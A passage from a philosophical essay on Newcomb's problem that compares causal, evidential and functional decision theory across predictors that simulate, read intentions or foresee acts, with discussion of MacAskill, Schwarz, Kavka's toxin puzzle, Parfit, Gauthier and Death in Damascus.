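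CDT and FDT give different recommendations when the predictor predicts a participant's choice using only a few lines on scratch paper. Those lines are not conscious, so a participant who knows that the predictor used nothing else also knows that she is not a simulation. CDT therefore recommends taking both boxes. FDT still recommends taking one, provided that the lines follow her reasoning and would have been different if her reasoning had been different.

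The causal route to one-boxing is also somewhat unstable. Suppose that a causalist is known to accept Neal's argument and always takes one box with a simulating predictor. Her choice is then easy to predict, so a sensible predictor would skip the computationally demanding simulation. But if she realises that the predictor has skipped it, she no longer has a reason to take one box. Neal's argument therefore works best for people who are hard to predict, since only they give the predictor a reason to run a full simulation.

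### Where FDT changes its verdict

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that most predictors would not model anyone's reasoning. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or know how the person chose in the past. It might also paint the transparent box the person's favourite colour to make it harder to leave behind. Any method that does better than chance can produce a Newcomb problem, and in most of these cases FDT would recommend taking both boxes, as CDT does. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for having FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

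A defender can accept those verdicts, and they seem right for a predictor who looks only at nationality. But they lead to a further objection. MacAskill imagines a physical process, like the lesion in the smoking case, that both inclines people to take one box and causes the money to be in the box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Suppose instead that an agent inspects the process, sees that it will make the person a one-boxer and puts the million in the box. MacAskill presumes that a follower of FDT would now want to take one box, and asks why adding the agent should matter so much. The agent might understand what it is doing fully, partly or not at all. One could also make the process itself more complicated by small steps until it resembled a predictor. At some point FDT's verdict has to change, although the payoffs and the accuracy can stay the same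 throughout.

The first example is weaker than the second, the gradual series. An agent who only inspects a lesion has not modelled the person's reasoning, so FDT can still recommend taking both boxes, as it does when a predictor tests for a gene.

Defenders of FDT reply that under every decision theory, a small change can sometimes reverse the recommendation. If one option is worth $999 and another $1,000, a $2 change can do so. CDT's recommendation can also reverse when a person becomes slightly more confident in one causal story than in another. On Neal's argument, CDT even recommends taking both boxes with the passport reader but only one with the simulator, though the two predictors are equally accurate.

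This answers part of the objection. When expected values cross, the options are almost equally good at the crossing point, so a small mistake there costs little. FDT's series would look like that if dependence came in degrees. Let d be the probability that the forecast would have changed along with the output of the person's procedure. One box is then ahead by

d × $1,000,000 − $1,000

which rises smoothly from −$1,000 when d is 0, through zero when d is 0.001, to $999,000 when d is 1. But if a process either runs her algorithm or doesn't, with nothing in between, the advantage leaps from one end of that range to the other after a tiny physical change. MacAskill's objection works against the second version of FDT and not against the first. Yudkowsky and Soares have no finished account of dependence that would settle which version is theirs.

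MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one does not. If the sign has its usual meaning abroad, the two calculators compute different things. If it has the opposite meaning there, they compute the same thing in different notation. Nothing inside the machines determines which reading is correct, and he thinks the same is true of a person and her simulation. He adds that on most accounts of computation a physical process runs very many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match FDT's algorithm under some reading, a person imagining the algorithm giving a different output would have to imagine a different economy as well.

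FDT's defenders could stop looking for such a fact and instead count two processes as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives those of the other, and if the person can make use of the match. The calculators then count as equivalent, and so do a person and her simulation. A match with the economy would not count unless someone could identify and exploit it. This makes FDT's advice depend on which matches a person can find, so two people facing the same predictor may correctly choose differently.

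Another response is that many people already need there to be a fact about which computation a brain or machine is running, because they think a mind consists in running the right computation. Neal's argument also relies on such a fact, since his simulated person exists only if the predictor's computer really runs her mind. If MacAskill is right that this depends on an arbitrary reading of symbols, a causalist has no firm reason to think she might be a simulation, and both arguments for one-boxing are weakened.

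### Schwarz's criticisms and the replies

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, after which the editors rejected it. Much of his criticism concerns what a follower of FDT has to imagine. In Schwarz's reading, she asks what would happen if FDT recommended taking both boxes, rather than what would happen if she took them. Mathematics determines which act FDT recommends in a given problem, so at least one of the recommendations she considers is mathematically impossible.

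He sees no good model of how to reason from such a supposition. In mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT in fact recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends both implies that the opaque box is empty and also that it is full. The usual rules of probability don't help, because they require anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them, including that the supposition is false. It is also unclear how much else should change under the supposition, such as whether FDT would give different answers to other problems.

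Schwarz suggests an easier supposition: that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. This is an ordinary possibility, since such agents could exist. It also seems to be enough for a simulating predictor, whose forecast depends on what kind of agent she is. Using this supposition would bring FDT close to the theories that evaluate a person's decision rule.

The difference matters in a case he calls Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. Followers of CDT in his position don't have children and live happier lives. Under FDT, the son's choice counts as settling his father's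 merely because the father used the same theory, even though the father is not a predictor and has modelled nobody. Under the narrower supposition, about what kind of agent the son is, the father's choice need not change.

One commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the cases in which FDT does badly are impossible if predictors are perfect, and improbable if they are merely very good. In Procreation, the grandfather would have faced the same choice as the father, as would every generation before him, so the story can't be consistent if every generation is sure to choose alike. Schwarz answered that he had never meant the predictors or the father to be infallible. He granted that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he thought it fairer to compare how people do once they are in a given situation, however they got there, and by that measure selfish followers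 of CDT generally do better. In Procreation, he could see no statistical sense in which FDT does better.

Another reply concerned blackmail. Suppose a person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and the blackmailer is very good at predicting who will pay. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who would refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz calls this insane, because she is already being blackmailed. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that she can't be sure of that, because she may be only the hypothetical version of herself that the blackmailer considered when deciding whether to go ahead. If she refuses, the reader argued, she probably is.

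This resembles Neal's argument, but Schwarz has a good answer to it. He is sure that he is real, and nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. A conscious simulation would be a real person with a decision to make, so someone being blackmailed could wonder whether she was one. But if the blackmailer only thought about what she would do, there is no simulated person she might be. Her reason to refuse then has to come from FDT's claim that her decision procedure determines what the blackmailer concluded, a claim Schwarz rejects.

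## A predictor that reads intentions

A predictor can detect a person's intention instead of following the reasoning that leads to it. Suppose a scanner detects whether she intends to take one box or both, and the predictor fills the opaque box only if she intends to take one. Up to this point the predictor is endogenous, because her principles shaped her intention and different principles would usually have led to a different forecast. But if she changes her mind after the scan, on her way to the boxes, the forecast stays the same.

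### The toxin puzzle

The best-known story about such a predictor is in Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). An eccentric billionaire shows someone a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she fully trusts will check for the intention. She will know by 10 a.m. whether she has the money, and she is then free not to drink the toxin.

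| | Scanner finds the intention | Scanner finds no intention |
|---|---|---|
| She drinks | $1,000,000 and a day's illness | A day's illness |
| She does not drink | $1,000,000 | Nothing |

Like two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, not drinking is better in both columns, because it spares her the illness whatever the scanner found. The illness corresponds to the $1,000 that a one-boxer leaves behind.

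At first she thinks she can easily get the million by forming the intention and then skipping the drink, but someone who plans to skip the drink doesn't intend to drink. Planning to change her mind after midnight fails for the same reason. Kavka remarks that at most she then intends to intend. Her son suggests giving herself another reason to drink, such as a contract that would hand all her assets to the political party she likes least if she doesn't. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's terms forbid this, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. The mother then remembers Newcomb's problem and hopes to learn that earlier winners were exactly the people who drank, but nobody has received the offer before. As midnight approaches, she is gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink.

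Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the act, and not something a person can simply perform, like a command to oneself. The million is a reason to *intend* to drink but not a reason to drink, because drinking does nothing to help the person get the money. People can't intend whatever it would pay them to intend, just as they can't believe whatever it would pay them to believe.

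Her own foresight keeps her from forming the intention. She cannot intend to drink the toxin if she is convinced that she won't. She expects to act tomorrow on the reasons she has then, and she can see that she will have no reason to drink. She has in effect predicted her own act, and the scanner only detects the resulting lack of intention. Someone who thought less carefully might, at five to midnight, sincerely resolve to drink, win the million, and realize only the next morning that drinking the toxin had become pointless.

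With a less reliable scanner, a person who could form the intention to drink would still benefit from it, though by less. Wapner (2024) considers a lie detector and estimates that current methods recognise true statements about 70% to 80% of the time, and false ones about as often. If both rates were 75%, a person who falsely claimed that she would drink would have a 25% chance of winning Kavka's $1 million prize, an expected value of $250,000. A sincere claim would have an expected value of $750,000, less the harm of the illness if she drank.

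### The traveller in the desert

A person who can read faces can take the place of the scanner. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He has no money with him, so he promises the only other driver a large reward if she takes him home. But a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away when he lies, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Once he was home, paying would only make him worse off. He knows that he wouldn't pay, and the driver can tell, so he spends the night in the desert.

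Deciding to pay would help the traveller greatly, but Parfit argues that he can't decide to: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." If he finds that he can, he must have been wrong to think that he never acts against his own interests. This is the toxin puzzle again, except that paying a rescuer keeps a promise and benefits someone, while drinking the toxin benefits nobody. A reader who is sure that the traveller should pay may be responding to the promise rather than to the structure of the case.

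In both stories the person acts after learning the forecast. The traveller is already home, and the recipient of the million has seen her bank balance. The stories are therefore closer to the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes than to the standard one. EDT helps no more than CDT, because paying is no longer evidence of rescue and drinking is no longer evidence of the million. A follower of either theory who foresees this will stay in the desert. Under FDT, she should pay and drink, provided that she forecasts her action using the same procedure that later chooses it. When she imagines that procedure giving the other answer tomorrow, she also imagines it giving that answer tonight, which would lose her the prize.

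### Whether a useful disposition makes its acts rational

The philosopher David Gauthier reached similar verdicts without appealing to copies or algorithms. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, he argued in *Morals by Agreement* that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards people who share it, and then rational to act on it. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) develops the idea further, building on and sometimes departing from several earlier papers, including "In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor" (1989).

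His main example, adapted from David Hume, has two farmers. The first farmer's crops will be ready next week and the second's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once he has had help, he would gain nothing by returning it. He is a poor liar, and his neighbour will help only if he sincerely assures her that he will return the help. If he weighs each act solely by its consequences from then on, he can't give that assurance, so he harvests alone.

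Gauthier takes this to show that the farmer is reasoning badly. He argues that a way of deliberating should be judged by its whole effect on how well a person's life goes, including the opportunities it opens. The farmer's life goes better if his way of deliberating lets him give sincere assurances and then honour them. That way of deliberating is therefore rational, and so is the act it recommends, even though by then he would gain more by breaking his word. Gauthier adds that a commitment binds a person only if keeping it would leave her better off than if she had never made it.

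Drinking the toxin passes that test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither, so Gauthier would drink. To support this, he imagines a person who lets someone tie her to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth that will release the toxin in the morning. If that were the only way to convince the donor, the million would be worth a terrible night. Deciding to drink is less unpleasant than a night on the couch, so he thinks it must be rational too. The same test favours taking one box when the predictor reads intentions, since someone who plans to take one box and does so gets $1,000,000, while someone who never had that plan gets $1,000.

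The couch example shows that it can be worth ensuring that one will drink. But a person tied to the couch makes no choice in the morning, so the example can't show that drinking would be a rational choice. Parfit agrees that the traveller should become trustworthy if he can, but denies that acting on a rational disposition is therefore rational. In his case Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him. Parfit argues that taking the drug is rational but that what the man does under its influence is not. He calls this "rational irrationality".

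Gauthier answered that the crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, therefore changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. In this version, the man's acts have only bad effects. He burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. On Gauthier's view this would still be rational, since it comes from a disposition that was worth having.

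Another of Parfit's cases concerns two people on a desert island, neither of whom can deceive the other. One enslaves the other by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The victim escapes by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and the bomber, seeing this, gives up. Then in a moment of forgetfulness the bomber threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. Should the other refuse and die? Parfit distinguishes three versions of Gauthier's view, which also give different answers about the toxin:

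| It is rational to act on a disposition if ... | The coconut | The coconut, if the disposition once saved the victim's life | The toxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| acquiring it seemed, with good reason, likely to help | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Drink |
| there is still reason to think that acquiring it helped overall | Hand it over | Refuse and die | Drink |
| there is reason to think that having it helps now | Hand it over | Hand it over | Do not drink |

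Parfit reports that Gauthier once held the first version and later moved to the second, which resembles his limit on commitments. Only the third avoids a pointless death in both coconut cases. But it gives up the verdict Gauthier wanted about promises, because trustworthiness helps people while they negotiate an agreement and may only hurt them when they have to keep it. The toxin case is an especially clear example, because the intention to drink stops being useful right after midnight.

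Gauthier complains that his critics leave a rational person trying to outwit her own rationality. Parfit denies that this is a defect, because under the standard theory of self-interest people should also acquire the useful disposition. The two theories differ only on whether the resulting act is rational. In Kavka's story, however, a million dollars depends on that difference. The rules forbid drugs and hypnosis, so someone who thinks that drinking would be irrational has no obvious way to intend it, whereas someone who agrees with Gauthier can simply decide to drink.

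The payoff is no evidence that Gauthier is right, just as a reward for believing in a flat Earth is no evidence that the Earth is flat. Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a form of this reply. Gauthier's theory conflicts with the standard theory, so it is false if the standard theory is true. If the standard theory is false, its advice to believe Gauthier's theory doesn't support that belief. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post discussing Gauthier's position, connects this reply with the argument that people should ask which decision theory pays best, not which decision does. Parfit's cases show that answering the first question doesn't automatically answer the second.

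### Changing the plan after the reading

Suppose that a perfect intention reader examines 1,000 people facing Newcomb's boxes. Half intend to take one box and half intend to take both. Later, 50 of those who intended to take one box change their minds:

| Plan at the reading | Act | People | Winnings each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | 450 | $1,000,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | 50 | $1,001,000 |
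| Both boxes | Both boxes | 500 | $1,000 |

The 50 people who intended to take one box but then took both did best of all, although one-boxers average $1,000,000 and two-boxers about $92,000. Those averages look like a strong argument for taking one box, and a follower of EDT who considers only her act does so. But if she remembers intending to take one box, that memory screens off her act from the contents of the box, and she should take both according to EDT as well as CDT.

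A player therefore does best if the predictor detects an intention to take one box and the player then takes both. Nobody can plan to do this, because a perfect reader of intentions would detect the plan to switch and leave the opaque box empty. Only someone who changes their mind after the prediction, without having expected to, can get this result.

Spohn's solution to the toxin puzzle depends on a stricter notion of decision. In his version, the prize is $10,000 and a "cerebroscope" checks for the intention to drink. He considers two ways of modelling the case. If the person decides only when she stands before the glass, the reading is already over, and she should not drink. But the offer requires her to decide by midnight, and Spohn thinks that having decided rules out even the thought that she might reconsider. Her decision then causes both the reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink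 brings her $10,000 and a few unpleasant hours, and deciding not to brings her nothing, so she decides to drink and empties the glass the next day without further thought.

This account suits the toxin puzzle better than Newcomb's problem, as Spohn says, because in the toxin puzzle someone has explicitly asked for an early decision. It also explains why "intend to drink, then don't" is missing from her options, because a person who is decided in Spohn's sense has ruled it out. But Kavka's difficulty returns when she decides. She must commit herself to drinking while knowing that, if she reconsidered, she would find no reason to drink. Some people can do this, perhaps those who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise. Kavka allows that such people could win, but stipulates that his recipient isn't one of them.

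A better predictor could take later changes of mind into account. Besides reading a person's plan, it might detect that she tends to recalculate at the last minute, or that a clever friend will be waiting in the corridor. If it identified all 50 switchers, it would leave their boxes empty and they would get $1,000 each. A causalist could still point out that each person's box was already full or empty at the time of the choice, but could no longer cite anyone who took both boxes and got the million.

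### Shortening the time between reading and choice

Some philosophers think the predictor must anticipate every change of mind, or the problem isn't Newcomb's. In *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, Slezak (2005) raises this objection to Burgess, who divides the problem into two stages, a commitment before the brain scan and a choice after it. Slezak calls it futile to separate the two, since a reliable predictor would anticipate the attempt. He compares it to Somerset Maugham's story of a servant who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death already had an appointment with him. He thinks the only brain state that matters is the one at the moment of decision, which a person can't take into account while still deliberating. He concludes that the problem is a disguised game against oneself, with no right answer.

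This requires more of the predictor than his own version of the story does. His demon is right 95% of the time, and a scan taken the night before could be that accurate if no more than one person in twenty changed her mind. A person could then plan one choice and make another, and it is coherent to ask what she should do once she has formed her plan.

Slezak also argued in 2005 that because the problem is science-fictional, readers need not wonder how the predictor succeeds. By 2013, however, he was suggesting a mechanism, which according to Neal relied on electrical recordings from the scalp (EEG) that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of having made it. A predictor could detect this signal and use it to determine whether to fill the box before the person knew what she had decided.

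Neal finds it ridiculous to allow less than half a second between the prediction and the choice. He makes a similar complaint about an earlier version of the problem that gives participants one minute, noting that the paper proposing it clearly took longer to write. He objects because EDT and CDT recommend different choices only if the person can deliberate after the predictor has finished. With the EEG predictor, she does all her thinking before the contents of the box are settled. The decision she reaches produces the signal that determines what goes into the box. A causalist should therefore decide on one box, because this decision causes the million to be there.

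The designer of such a predictor could restore the conflict by filling the box in response to the signal and then giving the person an hour to reconsider. But the signal would show only what she had decided before that hour began, so the predictor could not use it to detect a later change of mind. Kavka's scanner has the same limitation, since it can detect what a person intends at midnight but not whether she will change her mind by the following afternoon.

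## A predictor that foresees the act itself

A scanner that reads intentions can miss a later change of mind, but a predictor that foresaw the act itself would always be right, even if someone chose at the last moment by tossing a coin. Such a predictor is exogenous, because a person's principles affect its forecast only through what she finally does.

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, did not require a perfect predictor. His being is "almost certainly" right, and Neal notes that Nozick declined to consider influence backwards in time. According to Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Newcomb did not insist on a perfect predictor either. Benford had worked with Newcomb and often discussed the puzzle with him. Newcomb said he would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. Neal leaves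 perfect predictors out of his analysis because he doesn't see how one could exist, or how a participant could be certain of having met one.

### Why the forecast always matches

The act might cause the forecast. A seer could observe the future act, much as a witness observes a present one, and fill the box accordingly. Taking one box would then cause the million to be there, through the earlier forecast. CDT counts all the effects of an act, including any in the past, so it recommends taking one box, which yields $1,000,000, over taking both, which yields $1,000. EDT and FDT also recommend taking one box.

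A causalist doesn't have to be sure of this. Let p be her probability that the predictor is such a seer, and suppose that otherwise her act has no effect on the box. Then:

Advantage of one box under CDT = p × $999,000 − (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 − $1,000

She should take one box if p is above 0.001, and a long and perfect record might persuade her that it is. Neal quotes McKay, who wondered in 2004 whether someone facing a perfect predictor could have reason to believe in backward causation. McKay thought that this raised too many new problems and turned to the possibility of cheating. She should also take one box if the predictor cheats by secretly filling the box after seeing her choice, because her choice then determines what is inside. Aaronson points out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that simulation also lets a choice affect the box without backward causation,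 because the chooser may be the simulated copy.

A forecast could also depend on the act without being caused by it. The forecast is right, and if the person had chosen differently, it would have been different and still right. One-boxers often assume this kind of foresight. It doesn't change CDT's advice to take both boxes, since the act still doesn't cause the money to be there. A follower of FDT would take one box, because if her decision procedure had told her to take both, she would have done so and the forecast would have been different.

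Finally, the forecasts may just have always been right so far, but such a record can be worth very little. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, quotes Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to the problem, which was that a predictor could easily be right 90% of the time by forecasting two boxes for everyone, since nearly everyone would take both. This predictor never fills the opaque box, so anyone who takes only that box leaves with nothing. If a thousand people have played and all took both boxes, its record is perfect. Fusco therefore requires that the forecast probably be right given each act, as Neal does.

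| Why the forecast matches the act | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act causes the forecast | One box | One box | One box |
| The forecast would have differed with the act, without causation | One box | Both | One box |
| The forecasts have always been right, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike | One box | Both | Depends on the method |

### Which "what if" to use

In the middle row of the table, everyone can agree that the predictor is right and that the act doesn't influence the past. They disagree about what would have happened if the person had chosen differently. *Contingent Free Choice* (2019) describes the disagreement in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. A woman who has taken one box and found the million says that if she had taken both, the box would have been empty. For her, the nearest world in which she takes both is one where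 the predictor foresaw it. A man who has taken both and found the box empty says it would have been empty even if he had taken one. For him, the nearest world in which he takes one is one where the predictor was wrong.

One event can depend on another without being caused by it when both have a common cause. One might say that if the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm, although barometers don't cause storms. David Lewis defined causation by what would have happened otherwise, but he excluded "backtracking" statements, which reason from a change in the present to a change in the past. Two-boxers also exclude these statements when they choose, while one-boxers who rely on foresight include them.

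A predictor's infallibility does not settle this, because a predictor can be certain to be right about what people actually do and still have been wrong if they had done something else. Ahmed argues in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* that it is irrational to treat infallibility in this sense as making a difference, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. The expected payoffs support him, since neither EDT nor CDT treats the step from near-certainty to certainty as special. Under EDT, the advantage of taking one box is $979,000 at R = 0.99 and $999,000 at R = 1. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 at either accuracy.

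In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow describes a simpler choice with a forecast that is certain to be correct. A person may take the left box or the right box. Each holds $100 if the forecast was "left" and $10 if it was "right". Under EDT, the left box is worth $90 more. Under CDT, the person has no reason to prefer either, because both contain the same amount. A friend who could see inside both boxes would think it a waste to pay anything to take the left one instead of the right, whether she saw $100 or $10 in each. Gallow thinks the left box seems better because people confuse control over their beliefs about the money with control over the money.

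The friend's view is persuasive to someone who already treats the contents of the boxes as fixed. Someone who uses the one-boxer's "what if" will answer that the friend sees $100 only because the person is going to choose left. The case makes the causal position clearer but probably won't convert anyone.

### Laws of nature as a predictor

If the laws of nature are deterministic, they and the distant past together amount to a perfect forecast of every choice. Ahmed and the philosopher Adam Elga have used this to construct a dilemma for CDT, which Fusco tries to answer. Suppose a woman is 99% confident in a certain deterministic theory of physics. Let H be a description of the distant past which, if the theory is true, implies that she will now raise her hand. She faces two separate problems:

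| | Raises her hand | Keeps it down |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the theory | Wins if the theory is true | Wins if the theory is false |
| Bet on the past | $1,000,000 if H is true | $1,000,000 if H is true, plus $1,000 |

She should apparently raise her hand in the first problem, because she is confident in the theory. The second problem has the structure of Newcomb's problem, so a causalist keeps her hand down.

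It is hard to give both answers. Suppose she stays 99% confident in the theory whichever act she imagines. If she imagines raising her hand, H must be at least 99% likely, and if she imagines keeping it down, H can be at most 1% likely. In the second problem, raising her hand is worth at least $990,000 and keeping it down at most $11,000, so she should raise it. Suppose instead she holds the probability of H fixed at h, because she can't affect the past. If she imagines raising her hand, the theory can be true only if H is true, so the theory's probability is at most h. If she imagines keeping it down, the theory can be true only if H is false, so the probability that the theory is false is at least h. Betting against the theory is now at least as good as betting on it, even though she is 99% confident in it.

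Elga's proof assumes that the causalist brings the same probabilities to both problems. Fusco replies that a causalist who models deliberation in Skyrms's way can reject this assumption, because as a person deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will perform one act, and this changes what she believes about H. Even if this reply works, the dilemma shows that someone who imagines acting otherwise in a deterministic world must also imagine a different past or different laws. Causalists need an account of which to change, even if they dismiss the predictor as science fiction.

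### Games between people with perfect foresight

In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Ghislain Fourny, Stéphane Reiche and Jean-Pierre Dupuy build a theory of games on the one-boxer's counterfactual reasoning. Each player assumes that the other has correctly foreseen her move and would also have foreseen any other move she might have made. Game theorists usually assume instead that each player treats the other's earlier moves as fixed.

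Their assurance game has the same structure as Gauthier's story of the two farmers. Peter moves first. He can end the game, which gives him and Mary 0 each, or he can trust Mary. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives them 1 each, or cheat, which gives her 2 and Peter −1. On the usual reasoning, Mary would cheat and Peter knows this, so he ends the game.

If Mary were going to cheat, Peter, with perfect foresight, would have foreseen it and ended the game, so she would never have had the chance. The outcome in which she cheats is therefore contradictory, like a time traveller preventing his own grandparents from meeting. Peter's remaining possible payoffs are 0 if he ends the game and 1 if he trusts Mary, so he trusts her, and she cooperates.

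The general method starts at the first move and crosses out any outcome that the player, foreseeing it, would avoid because another move guarantees something better. When everything left on one branch is better for the player than everything left on the others, the player takes that branch, and the process repeats. Fourny and his co-authors prove that exactly one outcome remains in any finite game without chance or hidden information, if no player is indifferent between two outcomes. No other outcome is better for both players. In one of their examples, a referee adds dollars to a pot one at a time, and two players take turns deciding whether to take the pot. On the usual reasoning, the first player takes it at once, but with perfect foresight the players leave it until the last move.

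This result is attractive, but it depends on a belief that the players have no independent reason to hold. Once Peter has trusted her, Mary can see that she would get 2 by cheating. She refrains because she thinks he would have foreseen it, even though he has already moved. A two-boxer in her place would cheat, and Peter would turn out to have been wrong. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* works out what happens among people who all think as Mary does. It treats both her reasoning and the two-boxer's as rational, and doesn't try to show that hers is correct.

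### Two probability structures

Wolpert and Benford also trace the dispute to different assumptions, but they locate the difference in the probabilities. The joint probability of a choice and a forecast can be written in two ways:

P(choice and forecast) = P(forecast | choice) × P(choice)

P(choice and forecast) = P(choice | forecast) × P(forecast)

Fearful, a one-boxer, uses the first line, in which the predictor's skill fixes the probability of each forecast given the choice. The person controls only the probability of the choice, so taking one box is best. Realist, a two-boxer, uses the second line, in which the predictor fixes the probability of each forecast. The person controls the probability of the choice, which is the same whatever the forecast was, so taking both boxes is best.

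The assumption that the predictor is accurate about either choice conflicts with Realist's assumption that the choice is independent of the forecast. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about either choice, and the person takes one box with probability one half. The probability that they take one box is then 0.9 if the box is full and 0.1 if it is empty. The two assumptions are compatible only if the person is certain to make one particular choice. Since the same conflict arises at any accuracy above one half, Wolpert and Benford call perfect accuracy a red herring. They conclude that Newcomb's problem has no answer until someone specifies which of the two games the person is playing.

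Neal objects that Realist's game leaves out the predictor's skill, the defining feature of the problem. Two-boxers can accept that a passport reader's forecasts are strongly correlated with people's choices, because their argument requires only that the act not cause the forecast.

Wolpert and Benford give an example that seems to strengthen this objection. They say that because their mathematics does not mention time, it applies equally if the predictor makes its "prediction" after the choice, perhaps by watching it. But if the predictor watches the choice and then fills the box, a causalist will take one box. An analysis that treats this case the same as Newcomb's problem omits the difference two-boxers rely on. The usual story is indeed incomplete, because it gives no causal explanation of the forecast.

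### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, CDT gives the same advice however confident the person is about what she will do. In Death in Damascus, where some of Bell and colleagues' learners never settled on a policy, CDT's advice depends on that confidence. In the classic version by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, which Gallow works through, Death has predicted whether the traveller will go to Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting in the city he predicted. His predictions are extremely reliable, but he doesn't watch her, and her choice has no effect on where he is.

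Let p be her probability that she will go to Aleppo. Count survival as 1 and death as 0, and suppose for simplicity that she is certain the forecast is right. Death is then in Aleppo with probability p, so under CDT:

Value of Aleppo = 1 − p

Value of Damascus = p

| Her probability of going to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus | City CDT prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Damascus |
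| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Aleppo |

In Death in Damascus, a follower of CDT who expects to go to Aleppo thinks Damascus is safer. But as she leans towards Damascus, her probability of going to Aleppo falls, and once it is below one half, Aleppo looks safer. Under EDT, both cities are worth 0, because choosing either is conclusive evidence that Death is there. A follower of FDT is also indifferent, since she imagines Death waiting wherever her decision procedure sends her. Tossing a coin might help if Death could predict only the probability that she chooses each city, as in Bell and colleagues' version. It doesn't help if he foresees the act itself, because he also foresees how the coin lands.

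Gallow regards the reversal as a flaw in CDT. He thinks an option should not stop being rational just because the person is about to take it, and he has explored revisions of the theory that avoid this. But he also thinks CDT is right that if the traveller is on the road to Aleppo, then Death is in Aleppo and going to Damascus would save her life. A friend who knew where Death was would see this at once. The traveller can't escape the *belief* that she will die, and she may wrongly infer from this that she can't escape death.

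The same point holds when the predictor leaves something good. If a fairy godmother has left a cake in the city where she predicted the traveller would go, CDT favours whichever city the traveller already expects to visit.

Gallow can say that the other city would save the traveller because he stipulates that her choice has no effect on where Death is. Suppose Death were a seer and her choice caused his forecast. If she went to Damascus, he would be waiting there. CDT would then give both cities a value of 0, and the reversal would disappear. Someone who uses the one-boxer's "what if" reaches the same conclusion without backward causation.

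### News from the future

Gallow uses "foreknowledge" to mean a belief about future events that those events have caused, such as one based on the word of a truthful oracle. David Lewis thought such cases "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Gallow argues that they raise no new problems for CDT, though some raise old ones, such as the reversal in Death in Damascus.

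In one of his examples, Santa has left one gift for a girl and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. The girl has a sticker to put on either gift, and an oracle tells her that the gift she puts it on will contain the toy. Putting the sticker on her own gift would be excellent evidence that she has the toy. But it would not move the toy, so CDT gives her no reason to put the sticker on one gift rather than the other. Christopher Hitchcock has proposed a theory under which she should put it on her own.

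The girl's act affects the past because it helps cause what the oracle said. But the oracle's words had no influence on what Santa put in the gifts, whereas Newcomb's seer uses what he foresees to decide what to put in the box. Backward causation is therefore a reason to take one box, but only if the money depends on the forecast.

In another example, from Stern, an oracle tells a woman that her lungs will turn black. Smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening the lungs, and she would enjoy smoking. Stern thinks she should smoke, since she already knows her lungs will blacken. Gallow adds that hardly anything besides smoking blackens lungs, and he advises her not to smoke. If she smokes, the oracle was right, and her choice will probably kill her. If she refrains, she should conclude that the oracle was wrong or that she misremembers what it said.

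The oracle may announce the choice itself. Suppose a person can have $1 or $100, and the oracle says they will take the $1. Gallow thinks they should take the $100. He compares them to a man who knows he will oversleep and miss a meeting, and tells himself he therefore has no reason to get up. The man knows he will miss the meeting only because he is going to stay in bed. Similarly, if the person takes the $100, they never knew they would take the $1.

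### Showing the forecast to the chooser

In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the person learns the forecast by looking. Suppose the usual rule applies, so that the second box is full exactly when the predictor has forecast one-boxing. A person can have four plans:

| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Forecasts that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | "One box" only |
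| Take both | Take both | "Both boxes" only |
| Take one | Take both | Either |
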